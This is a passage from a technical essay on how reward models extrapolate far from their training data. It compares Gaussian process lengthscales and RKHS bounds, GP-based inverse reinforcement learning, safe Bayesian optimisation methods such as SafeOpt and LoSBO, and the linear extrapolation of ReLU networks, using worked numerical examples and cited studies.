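At a lengthscale of 10, the prior mean has little effect, and the prediction is close to the straight line through the two observations. Changing only the lengthscale can therefore move the Gaussian process's prediction at x = 3 anywhere from the prior mean to a linear trend.

As the lengthscale grows without bound, the kernel becomes flat over the range of the data, so this is called the flat limit. Driscoll and Fornberg showed in 2002 that noiseless interpolation with a Gaussian kernel becomes polynomial interpolation in this limit. For n observations on a line and a prior mean of 0, the result is the polynomial of degree at most n − 1 that passes through all of them. Two observations give a straight line, but eleven can give a polynomial of degree ten, which may rise or fall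 steeply just outside the data.

In the limit, Matérn kernels produce splines, which are piecewise polynomials that join smoothly. The Matérn-1/2 kernel gives straight lines between neighbouring observations and a constant beyond the last one, so the prediction at x = 3 is 0.8, the midpoint of the Lipschitz interval. The Matérn-3/2 kernel gives a cubic spline that continues as a straight line beyond the data, and its prediction at x = 3 is 2.0. The smoothness of the kernel therefore determines whether the last value or the last slope continues.

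*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) extends these results to noisy data and to the predictive variance. As the lengthscale grows and the kernel flattens, the functions can still vary if a second parameter, their vertical scale, grows too. The error bars then approach those of polynomial or spline regression instead of shrinking to zero. In some of the paper's numerical examples, the flat limit was a good approximation even for kernels that were far from flat.

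### Choosing the lengthscale from the data

Modellers usually choose the lengthscale that makes the observations most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the running example, with a Gaussian kernel, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, this gives a lengthscale of about 1.5 and raises the prediction at x = 3 from 0.14 to 0.58. The only evidence for that lengthscale is how much the reward changes between x = 0 and x = 1, so the prediction relies on the assumption that the reward varies at the same rate beyond x = 1.

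Now suppose both observations were 0.8. Two equal values become more probable as the lengthscale grows, so the maximum-likelihood lengthscale is infinite. The prediction is then 0.8 for every input, with a standard deviation of zero. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) proves that this happens for Matérn kernels whenever there are at least two noiseless observations and they all differ from the prior mean by the same constant. If a reward is learned this way, a batch of examples with identical scores could make the model predict that score for every other input with no uncertainty.

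The proof also shows that the lengthscale remains infinite if the modeller tries to fix the problem by using leave-one-out cross-validation, estimating the vertical scale at the same time, or fitting a prior mean with adjustable coefficients. Nearly constant observations give a finite lengthscale, but small changes in them can greatly change the predictive distribution.

Assuming some noise in the observations makes the predictions stable, although in numerical tests the estimated lengthscale could still be infinite if the assumed noise was large enough. A prior distribution over lengthscales keeps the estimate finite, but the result then depends on a prior that the modeller has little basis for choosing.

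Barthelmé and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying the flat limit, in which the lengthscale goes to infinity. In theory, the lengthscale that minimizes leave-one-out error can be arbitrarily large, and they advise caution when the data show a strong polynomial trend. Current software may miss very large lengthscales because the matrices become too difficult to invert, so numerical limits may determine whether a prediction follows the trend or returns to the prior mean.

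A finite, well-estimated lengthscale can still be wrong far from the training data. In *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data*, Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023) report that tuning a kernel typically gives the best results on new data from the training distribution, but can generalise poorly to data from other distributions. They tried three remedies: learning the smoothness of the functions more flexibly; replacing the Gaussian process with a Student-t process, which gives more probability to extreme functions; and passing the inputs through a neural network before applying the kernel. They found some evidence that the first two help.

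### A guarantee that levels off

The provable bound from the RKHS norm has the same shape as the standard deviation. To derive it, take a prior mean of 0 and write g for the true reward function. The RKHS has an inner product ⟨·,·⟩ with the property that g(x) = ⟨g, k(·, x)⟩ for every input x. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ), where w = K⁻¹k(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

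g(x) − μ(x) = ⟨g, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. The first norm is ‖g‖ₖ. Expanding the square of the second gives exactly σ(x)². For a general prior mean, the same steps apply to g − m, so

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖g − m‖ₖ · σ(x).

Noisy scores need a wider bound, which algorithms for safe optimisation use.

Suppose that the prior mean is 0 and ‖g‖ₖ ≤ 1. The error is then at most 0.99 at x = 3 and at most 1 everywhere. With L = 1, the Lipschitz interval allows an error of 2 at x = 3 and 99 at x = 100. The RKHS bound is much tighter mainly because of the assumed limit on the norm, not the observations. Even without any observed rewards, that assumption implies |g(x)| ≤ 1 everywhere, so the two observations reduce the worst-case error at x = 3 by only about 1%.

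The bound guarantees small errors far from the data only because it assumes that g − m, the difference between the true reward and the prior mean, has a finite RKHS norm. If the kernel decays and the inputs are unbounded, every function with a finite norm tends to zero far away. Sums of finitely many kernel bumps approximate such a function arbitrarily closely in norm, and the inequality |h(x)| ≤ ‖h‖ₖ √k(x, x), which holds for any function h in the space, makes the approximation equally close at every input. Each finite sum fades with distance, so the function does too. The assumption therefore requires the true reward to return to the prior mean far from the data.

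A bound on ‖g − m‖ₖ, the norm of the reward's deviation from the prior mean, can exclude even a constant reward. If the reward is 0.8 everywhere, this norm is zero when the prior mean is 0.8 but infinite on an unbounded domain when the prior mean is 0, even though a constant function is as smooth as possible. More generally, for inputs many lengthscales apart and a prior variance of 1, the squared norm is at least about the sum of the squared deviations from the prior mean at those inputs. If ‖g − m‖ₖ ≤ 2, the reward can therefore differ from the prior mean by 0.5 or more at no more than about 16 of these inputs, even if there are millions of them.

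Subtracting the squared norm needed to fit the data from the squared norm allowed for g gives a tighter bound. In the running example with prior mean 0, the smoothest function through both observations has a squared norm of 0.77. If ‖g‖ₖ ≤ 1, that leaves 0.23, so the error is at most √0.23 · σ(x), or about 0.47 at x = 3. The resulting interval at that point is [−0.33, 0.61]. If the true reward stayed at 0.8 beyond x = 1, it would fall outside this interval, because the assumed limit on the norm was too small.

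The assumption is often far milder on a bounded domain. Koepernik and Pfaff (2021), in *Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression in Metric Spaces*, note that the Laplace kernel's space on [0, 1] contains every continuously differentiable function. They prove that predictions converge to the true function if g − m has a finite norm and the sampling points eventually fill the domain. The theorem supports using Gaussian processes where data keep arriving, but it doesn't cover regions that no one samples.

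### Rewards learned with Gaussian processes

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations the reward function that an expert seems to be pursuing. They assume that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the expected total reward that follows, so the expert can make mistakes but rarely makes ones that lose a lot of reward. They model the reward as a Gaussian process over features of the state, with a prior mean of zero and a Gaussian kernel that has a separate learned weight for each feature.

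Their algorithm learns reward values at a set of reference states, which are the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. It gives every other state the posterior mean as its reward. To keep the computation manageable, it treats this mean as exact and sets its variance to zero. The planner therefore can't distinguish a reward of zero that the demonstrations support from one that comes only from the prior.

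The main test was a 32 × 32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects. The reward was positive for cells near both of two particular colours, negative for cells near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, both on the original grid and on new grids with the objects in other places. The new grids had the same size and number of colours, so the features, which measure distances to objects, covered much the same range. The true default reward also matched the prior mean of zero. The experiment is good evidence for generalisation to new arrangements, but a weak test of what happens far from the examples.

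Levine and colleagues also encountered infinite lengthscales. The likelihood could grow without limit as all feature weights went to zero and the learned rewards shrank, so they added a penalty on kernels that make two reference states almost perfectly correlated. For continuous features they used a different kernel, which first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens at both ends, so it maps very large feature values to nearly the same output. The predicted reward then levels off at a value that the data influence, instead of returning to zero.

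Lowering the constant prior mean would not make this method more cautious about unvisited states. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the expert's action probabilities unchanged, so a prior mean of −1 would lower all learned rewards by 1 without changing their ranking. States far from the reference states rank below those the expert seemed to seek out and above those the expert seemed to avoid. A designer who wants unfamiliar states to rank low needs a prior mean that is lower for those states than for familiar ones, or a separate penalty for uncertainty.

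Ranking unvisited states in the middle is a problem if they are dangerous, and they may be, since experts rarely demonstrate disasters. Lee, Choi and Oh (2016) point out that most inverse reinforcement learning methods lack information near regions of low reward. Their Gaussian process method also learns from demonstrations of what not to do, which adds data in some places where the reward estimate would otherwise return to the prior mean.

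Other successors changed which states count as close to the data. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) adapts the method to continuous control and puts its reference points on the demonstrated paths, where the examples are most informative, so the kernel and the prior determine the reward away from those paths. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) learns new features along with the reward, so two states that were far apart in the original features can become close.

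In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fit a Gaussian process to people's comparisons of trajectories, which are often easier to give than scores. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the researchers fix the reward of one arbitrary reference trajectory at zero, which they note is compatible with any set of preferences. But their prior mean is also zero, so the model predicts the same reward for a trajectory unlike any in the data as for the reference. Choosing a poor reference instead of a good one would therefore change how unfamiliar trajectories rank against familiar ones.

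Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with ten people who taught a robot arm a variant of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot learned a reward as a function of the speed and angle of its shots. Each method asked 15 questions, and five further random questions served as a test. Participants also rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9:

| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the best shot |
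|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The linear reward did badly partly because a linear function always reaches its maximum at the edge of the available range, so it could not give the highest reward to a target in the middle. A Gaussian process can have its maximum anywhere, including next to a well-liked example.

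With only two inputs, 15 well-chosen comparisons can cover much of the range of possible shots. In the simulations, the test and training trajectories came from the same distribution, although Bıyık and colleagues spread out the test trajectories so that rare behaviours counted as much as common ones. Neither experiment tested the zero reward that the model assigns to behaviour outside the range of its training data. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a later thesis, also combines Gaussian processes with chosen comparisons and gives the same reason for avoiding numerical scores. Without scores, researchers cannot directly check whether zero is a sensible default.

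## Safe Bayesian optimisation: acting on a smoothness guarantee

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function when each test is expensive. It fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses the model's predictions and error bars to choose the next test. It is often used to tune the controllers of robots and machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did this on physical hardware.

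When a bad setting can crash a robot or hurt a patient, the search has to avoid every input whose reward is below some threshold h, without knowing in advance which inputs those are. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos et al., 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for this problem. SafeOpt uses a smoothness assumption to decide which untested inputs it may try, so a wrong assumption can lead directly to a harmful test.

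### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant L for the unknown reward function f and a seed set of inputs that the user already knows to be safe. For each input x, the Gaussian process gives a confidence interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x). SafeOpt intersects this interval with all earlier ones for the same input, so the lower bound l(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises. Each round has four steps:

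1. Add an input x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
2. Find the potential maximisers, which are the safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
3. Find the potential expanders, which are the safe inputs that would certify something new if their reward were as high as their upper bound.
4. Test the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval, and update the Gaussian process.

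In the running example, take L = 1 and h = 0.1, so that both observed inputs are safe. Suppose noise leaves each tested reward uncertain by ±0.05. The lower bound at x = 1 is then 0.75, which certifies every input within 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of x = 1, up to x = 1.65. Inputs near this edge have wide intervals and could enlarge the safe set, so SafeOpt tends to test there next. If the lower bound at x = 1.65 is also 0.75, the safe set grows to x = 2.3, but if it is only 0.15, the set grows to x = 1.7.

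Testing an input x can certify other inputs as safe only within a distance (l(x) − h)/L of it. If rewards cannot exceed 1, this distance is at most 0.9 in the example, however often SafeOpt repeats the test. The point x = 3 is two units from the nearest observation, so SafeOpt has to test inputs in between first. If the lower bound were 0.75 at every input tested, the safe set would reach 1.65, 2.3, 2.95 and then 3.6, so three intermediate inputs would be enough.

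If the reward fell below 0.1 somewhere between x = 1 and x = 3, SafeOpt could never get past that stretch. Any input that certified the far side as safe would also certify the unsafe inputs in between, because they are closer to it. With two or more dimensions, SafeOpt may be able to go around the unsafe region.

Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best reward it could safely reach rather than the best reward overall. An input counts as reachable if an algorithm could certify it as safe, step by step from the seed set, knowing the reward of each safe input to within ε. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only safe inputs and eventually finds one whose reward is within ε of the best reachable one.

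SafeOpt was also tested on recorded muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. It safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon chose configurations below the safety threshold. But the kernel had been fitted to data from 351 stimulations, which a doctor treating the first patient would not have.

### The confidence bound for noisy scores

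SafeOpt's guarantee requires a multiplier β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for every input x and every round t.

The function f is fixed here, and the probability refers only to the noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a multiplier that follows from a result in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

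βₜ = ‖f‖ₖ + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

- ‖f‖ₖ is the RKHS norm of the unknown function, which is the whole multiplier when there is no noise. Since nobody knows it, an assumed upper limit B takes its place.
- R describes the size of the noise. Normal noise with standard deviation R qualifies, and so do zero-mean errors that never exceed R.
- λ is the noise variance that the modeller enters into the Gaussian process.
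- Kₜ is the kernel matrix K for the inputs tested so far. Its determinant grows as tests accumulate, which allows for the growing number of noisy results.
- δ is the permitted probability of failure. A smaller δ makes the interval wider.

Suppose errors never exceed 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. For the two inputs of the running example and a Gaussian kernel with lengthscale 1, the second term is about 4.2. If ‖f‖ₖ is at most 1, the multiplier is 5.2, and the interval at x = 1 is about ±0.5. The older formula that Sui and colleagues used has a factor of 300 under the square root. In the same setting, it gives a multiplier above 400 and an interval of more than ±40 at an already tested input.

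Some popular versions of SafeOpt leave out L and certify an input if its own lower confidence bound is at least h. With noiseless observations, a prior mean of 0, h = 0.1 and B = 1, this rule certifies inputs up to x = 1.78 in the running example. The limit falls to x = 1.46 if B = 2 and to x = 1.10 if B = 10. The lower bound returns to −B far from the data, so this rule also stops certifying inputs at a distance that depends on the lengthscale and B.

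### Constants in place of the bound

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced βₜ with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, so the theorem no longer applies. Users cannot find a good constant by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first test. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most algorithms still fix the multiplier.

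To see how often a constant β fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval [−2, 2], each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations, with all inputs in [0, 1], and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. With β = 2, the function left the confidence band somewhere on [−2, 2] in 27% of data sets on average.

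The rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Extrapolation probably explains much of this. Three quarters of the interval was outside the sampled part, and the lengthscale was only about 0.14, so over most of that region the band was close to 0 ± 2 whatever the data showed. A function that exceeds 2 there leaves the band almost every time. SafeOpt doesn't test points that far from its data, so this experiment alone is weak evidence of how often it would test an unsafe point.

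They therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. All runs used a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function, and those with an assumed norm used δ = 0.01:

| Multiplier | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
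| Valid formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Final performance measures how far the input the model rates best has moved from the threshold towards the true maximum. The 28.6% comes from the worst of the 100 functions, but even the average with β = 2 is almost four times the permitted 1%. When the assumed norm was too low, the average stayed just under 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and for one of them more than 13% of runs were unsafe.

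The bottom two rows show why deliberately guessing high is not a good solution. Even with the true norm, almost a third of runs did not start, and doubling the norm raised that share to two thirds. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what a cautious guess would be. Mathematicians can express the norm in several ways, for instance as a sum over a function's frequencies that gives high frequencies more weight, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to turn what engineers know about a machine into a numerical upper limit on the norm.

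### A safe set from slopes alone

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), changes only the rule for the safe set. If a test at x gave the score y, and measurement errors never exceed E, then LoSBO adds every x′ with

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The left-hand side is the Lipschitz lower limit at x′, reduced by E to allow for measurement error, so every input that LoSBO adds is safe. With E = 0.05, a score of 0.8 at x = 1 shows that inputs up to x = 1.65 are safe, as in the worked example, but now with certainty instead of high probability. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe input to test next. A wrong kernel, lengthscale or multiplier can therefore slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. SafeOpt lacks this protection. When Fiedler and colleagues gave it a lengthscale four times too long, unsafe tests occurred even though the formula for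 βₜ was valid.

In the experiments with 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe tests, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. It was certain to make no unsafe tests, because Fiedler and colleagues supplied an error bound and took L from the true function, then added 10%. The experiments are good evidence that LoSBO searches efficiently when L is correct, but they don't test whether an engineer could find a correct L.

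LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a near-optimal reachable input. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, although they never encountered such a function.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Estimating L from tests on the real system would not help at the start, because those tests would already have to be safe.

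### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (*PACSBO*, 2024) object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and call estimating the Lipschitz constant "a delicate problem in itself". Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, 2025) consider this estimation "similarly nontrivial" to estimating the norm.

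In one of their examples, a system multiplies any disturbance by a at each step. After 100,000 steps, a disturbance has almost vanished if a = 0.9999, but has grown about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. A tiny change in a can therefore drastically change a reward that depends on the disturbance. The example concerns the norm, but it makes a small Lipschitz constant equally implausible near the edge of stability.

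LoSBO's Lipschitz bound is still a weaker assumption than SafeOpt's norm bound, although it can be just as hard to check. With a Gaussian kernel of lengthscale ℓ and prior variance 1, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. The converse is false, since a function with a single kink can have a small Lipschitz constant and an infinite norm.

Tokmak and colleagues replace the guessed norm with an estimate updated every round. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, each a weighted sum of kernel bumps that fits the observations up to noise, and calculates their norms. It discards the largest norms, roughly 80 with the paper's settings, as outliers and uses the largest remaining one as B. B also replaces L, because it limits how much the function can change between two inputs.

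The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Under this assumption and with the paper's settings, the probability that every test is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This bound holds with 99% confidence, since the 1,000 generated functions might be an unrepresentative sample. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function. *PACSBO* had instead assumed that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true function's norm.

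The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. But these functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the result is weak evidence about rewards from other sources. In another experiment, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt tested unsafe inputs when it assumed a norm of 1 and missed the optimum when it assumed 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also tuned two parameters of a real pendulum's controller in 30 rounds without an unsafe test. These experiments compared it with SafeOpt but not with LoSBO.

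All these methods need a safe seed set. Their other assumptions and guarantees differ:

| Method | Further assumptions | Safety of all tests | Finds a near-optimal reachable input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, valid βₜ | Correct kernel, norm limit B, Lipschitz constant L, noise size R | Probability at least 1 − δ | Proven |
| SafeOpt, constant β | None that would justify the constant | No guarantee | No guarantee |
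| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant L, noise limit E | Certain | Not proven |
| SafeOpt with estimated norm | Correct kernel, noise size R, true norm distributed like those of the random functions | Probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), with confidence 1 − κ | Not proven |

Here γ is the permitted probability that the norm estimate is too low, and κ is the permitted probability that the sample of random functions is unrepresentative.

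Researchers still use the norm assumption, partly because relying on Lipschitz constants can require more data when a system acts over many steps. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known limit on the norm of the errors in a model of the system's dynamics, and notes that with Lipschitz constants instead, the amount of data needed would grow exponentially with the number of steps.

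Researchers from both sides of the dispute have since worked together on estimating the norm. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) use the fact that the norm of the smoothest function through the data rises towards the true function's norm as samples become denser. For Matérn and similar kernels, they prove how the speed of this rise depends on the true function's smoothness. Their method computes the smoothest function's norm at several sampling densities, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates it to infinitely dense samples. A second version estimates an upper limit on the true norm.

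The method requires noiseless samples throughout the domain, all of them safe to take, and a true function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It doesn't cover the Gaussian kernel. An engineer can meet these conditions when approximating a slow but known controller on a computer. SafeOpt addresses a problem in which the engineer doesn't yet know which inputs are safe, so sampling the whole domain first would risk the unsafe evaluations that SafeOpt is meant to avoid.

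## ReLU networks: the last trend continued in a straight line

Neural networks have no lengthscale or Lipschitz constant to set, but ReLU networks still behave fairly simply far from the data, where the output along any direction eventually becomes a straight line. In the running example, continuing the slope of 0.6 between the two observations gives a reward of 2.0 at x = 3 and 3.2 at x = 5.

### Why the output ends in a straight line

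Suppose a network has a single input x and one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of the point −b/w and a sloping line on the other. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units, so it can bend only at these points, and n units provide at most n of them. Beyond the last point, no unit switches on or off, so the output keeps the same slope.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the argument for any number of inputs and layers. Inputs that switch on the same set of units form a region. Within a region, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, so the whole network is too. N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is convex because it is defined by linear inequalities, and a ray that leaves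 a convex region never re-enters it. The ray therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region, where the output follows a straight line. The argument also holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling.

More training data doesn't change this straight-line behavior either. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with twelve hidden units on the function x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mainly moved the breakpoints to better positions within the training range. They contained no information about where the network should bend outside that range.

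### Classifiers that become certain

A classifier computes a score for each class and usually converts these into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Far out along a ray, every score of a ReLU classifier changes linearly with distance. The score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 1. In a classifier with two classes, if the scores start equal and their difference grows by 0.6 per unit of distance, the class with the higher score has a probability of 99.8% after ten units.

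Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in any region. They consider this condition very weak because ordinary training is unlikely to produce exact ties. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to make classifiers less confident, only delays the effect. By contrast, a network built from Gaussian bumps approaches equal probabilities for all classes because all its scores fade to zero. A Gaussian process with a decaying kernel returns to its prior mean for the same reason.

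The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so points far enough along a ray are no longer valid images. Hein and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers to give every class equal probability on random noise and on the nearby variations of it that produced the most confidence. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far enough from the data.

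Both remedies rely on an output that means "unknown". A reward function has no such output, so a designer adapting them would have to decide what reward to give an unfamiliar input.

### How soon the line begins

Counting regions shows that the output eventually becomes linear, but the last breakpoint could be a million units away. The argument also doesn't cover the infinitely wide networks described by the neural tangent kernel, which have infinitely many breakpoints.

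Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks in this infinite-width limit, trained with squared loss. Take any direction v from the origin, go out to the point tv, and measure the slope over a further step h. As t grows,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v,

where the constant β_v depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the slope and β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so being ten times further out makes the output about ten times closer to linear.

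The proof uses the fact that the trained network is a weighted sum of fixed random features, with the smallest weights that fit the data. Each feature belongs to a random unit and can bend the output only at the unit's breakpoint, where it switches on or off. With one input and standard normal weights and biases, the share of units with a breakpoint beyond t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% for t = 1, 10% for t = 3 and 3% for t = 10.

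The features grow with t, so a unit that switches far out can have a large effect. But the share of units that switch between t and t + h is about h/(πt²), which shrinks faster than the features grow, so the slope approaches a constant.

Wu and colleagues extend the result to deeper fully connected networks. Their kernel has no bias terms, which makes linearity easier to obtain. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so the output is exactly linear along any ray from the origin.

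### Which straight line?

The theorem of Xu and colleagues shows that the slope settles, but not that it settles at the slope seen in the data. The running example shows the difference. With one input x and a constant extra input of 1 that supplies the biases, their kernel is, up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = 2(π − θ)(1 + xx′) + |x − x′|,

where θ is the angle between the vectors (x, 1) and (x′, 1). Fitting the two observations with this kernel gives a function with a kink at x = 1, where the slope drops from 0.61 to 0.44. Beyond that point the slope stays between 0.43 and 0.44, so the output is almost exactly linear from the edge of the data, but less steep than the line through the observations.

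| Method | Two units past the last observation | Four units past it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through both observations | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| Infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network | 1.66 | 2.53 |
| The same network, with 10 added to every input | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian process, Gaussian kernel, prior mean 0, lengthscale 1 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Adding 10 to every input leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so it would not affect the Lipschitz interval or the Gaussian process. The shift does change the network's predictions, because the neural tangent kernel also depends on where the inputs lie relative to the origin. A straight line through the shifted observations would pass through −5.8 at the origin, which requires large weights. The network with the smallest weights fits the rise by bending near the observations and is almost flat beyond them.

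In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) proves that an infinitely wide two-layer network behaves like a quadratic function near the origin when all training inputs lie extremely far from the origin in the same direction. This is plausible because, in one dimension, half of the breakpoints lie between −1 and 1, so the output can bend in many places there. Kim presents the result as a complement to that of Xu and colleagues, who study inputs far from the origin. The setting is unusual in practice, because developers often centre their data, but it shows that being far from the data and being far from the origin can lead to different behaviour.

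A different measure of simplicity gives the straight line exactly. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) considers networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit the observations perfectly, and selects those with the smallest sum of squared weights. These are also the networks whose slope changes least in total. Bending beyond the last observation would add to that total without improving the fit, so these networks continue the line through the last two observations. In the running example, they predict 0.2 + 0.6x for every x.

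Hanin's networks also have a separate linear term, and the sum of squares excludes both this term and the biases. He doesn't study whether gradient descent finds such networks, but says this is plausible, though "by no means obvious", when a small penalty on the weights fades during training.

### Smooth and still growing

The line 0.2 + 0.6x is as smooth as a function can be and satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 0.6 everywhere, but it still grows without limit. At x = 3, its value of 2.0 is the upper end of the Lipschitz interval for L = 0.6. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the line predicts impossible rewards above 1 once x passes about 1.33.

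Hanin proves that his networks are never steeper than the true function, whose maximum slope is L. With m equally spaced examples between 0 and 1, the error within that range therefore stays below 2L/m. Outside it, the error could grow by 2L for every unit of distance, because the true function could fall at rate L while the network's prediction rises at the same rate.

The prediction also depends heavily on the last two observations. Suppose we add a third observation at x = 1.1, where L = 1 allows any reward from 0.7 to 0.9. If the reward is 0.9, the final slope is 1 and the prediction at x = 3 is 2.8. If it is 0.7, the slope is −1 and the prediction is −1.2. A change of 0.2 in one reward, which could easily be a scoring error, therefore moves the prediction from one end of the Lipschitz interval for L = 1 at x = 3 to the other.

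If the final slope is upward, a system that maximizes predicted reward picks an input at the edge of the available range, as with the linear reward in the mini-golf experiment. Q-values that rise outside the data cause a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning.

### Experiments with trained networks

In real networks, unlike infinitely wide ones, training changes the features. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026) point out in *Beyond ReLU* that the kernel theory can't model all aspects of neural network behaviour. Evidence that real networks extrapolate linearly therefore has to come from experiments.

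Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer on simple functions of one, two or eight inputs. The training inputs lay in a cube or on a sphere around the origin. The researchers also varied the learning rate, batch size and starting weights, for over 2,000 combinations in all. For each trained network, they recorded 100 predictions along each of 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training region and extending ten times its radius. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions. In the appendix, they report that R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, though in the main text they write "always".

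A straight line fits even the exact parabola x² with an R² of about 0.96 over the same range, so an R² of 0.99 is less demanding than it sounds. The results therefore show that the networks didn't continue the curves they had learned, but their outputs could still have bent somewhat just outside the data.

Whether linear extrapolation predicts correctly depends on the true function. The networks fitted quadratic, cosine and square-root functions well inside the training range but failed outside it. They extrapolated linear functions well across many training settings. For the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along each ray from the origin, they did so only with suitable settings.

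Rocha and colleagues likewise report almost no error for a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval containing the kink at zero. They add that the training data must include every bend of the true function. A large enough ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but training on three teeth gives it no information about the other 47.

### When the straight line is correct

A ReLU network can extrapolate wrongly even if the true reward is linear. Suppose the reward is β·x, a weighted sum of d inputs. Ordinary linear regression needs d independent examples to find the weights. Xu and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network recovers the function exactly, at every input, from 2d examples consisting of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites.

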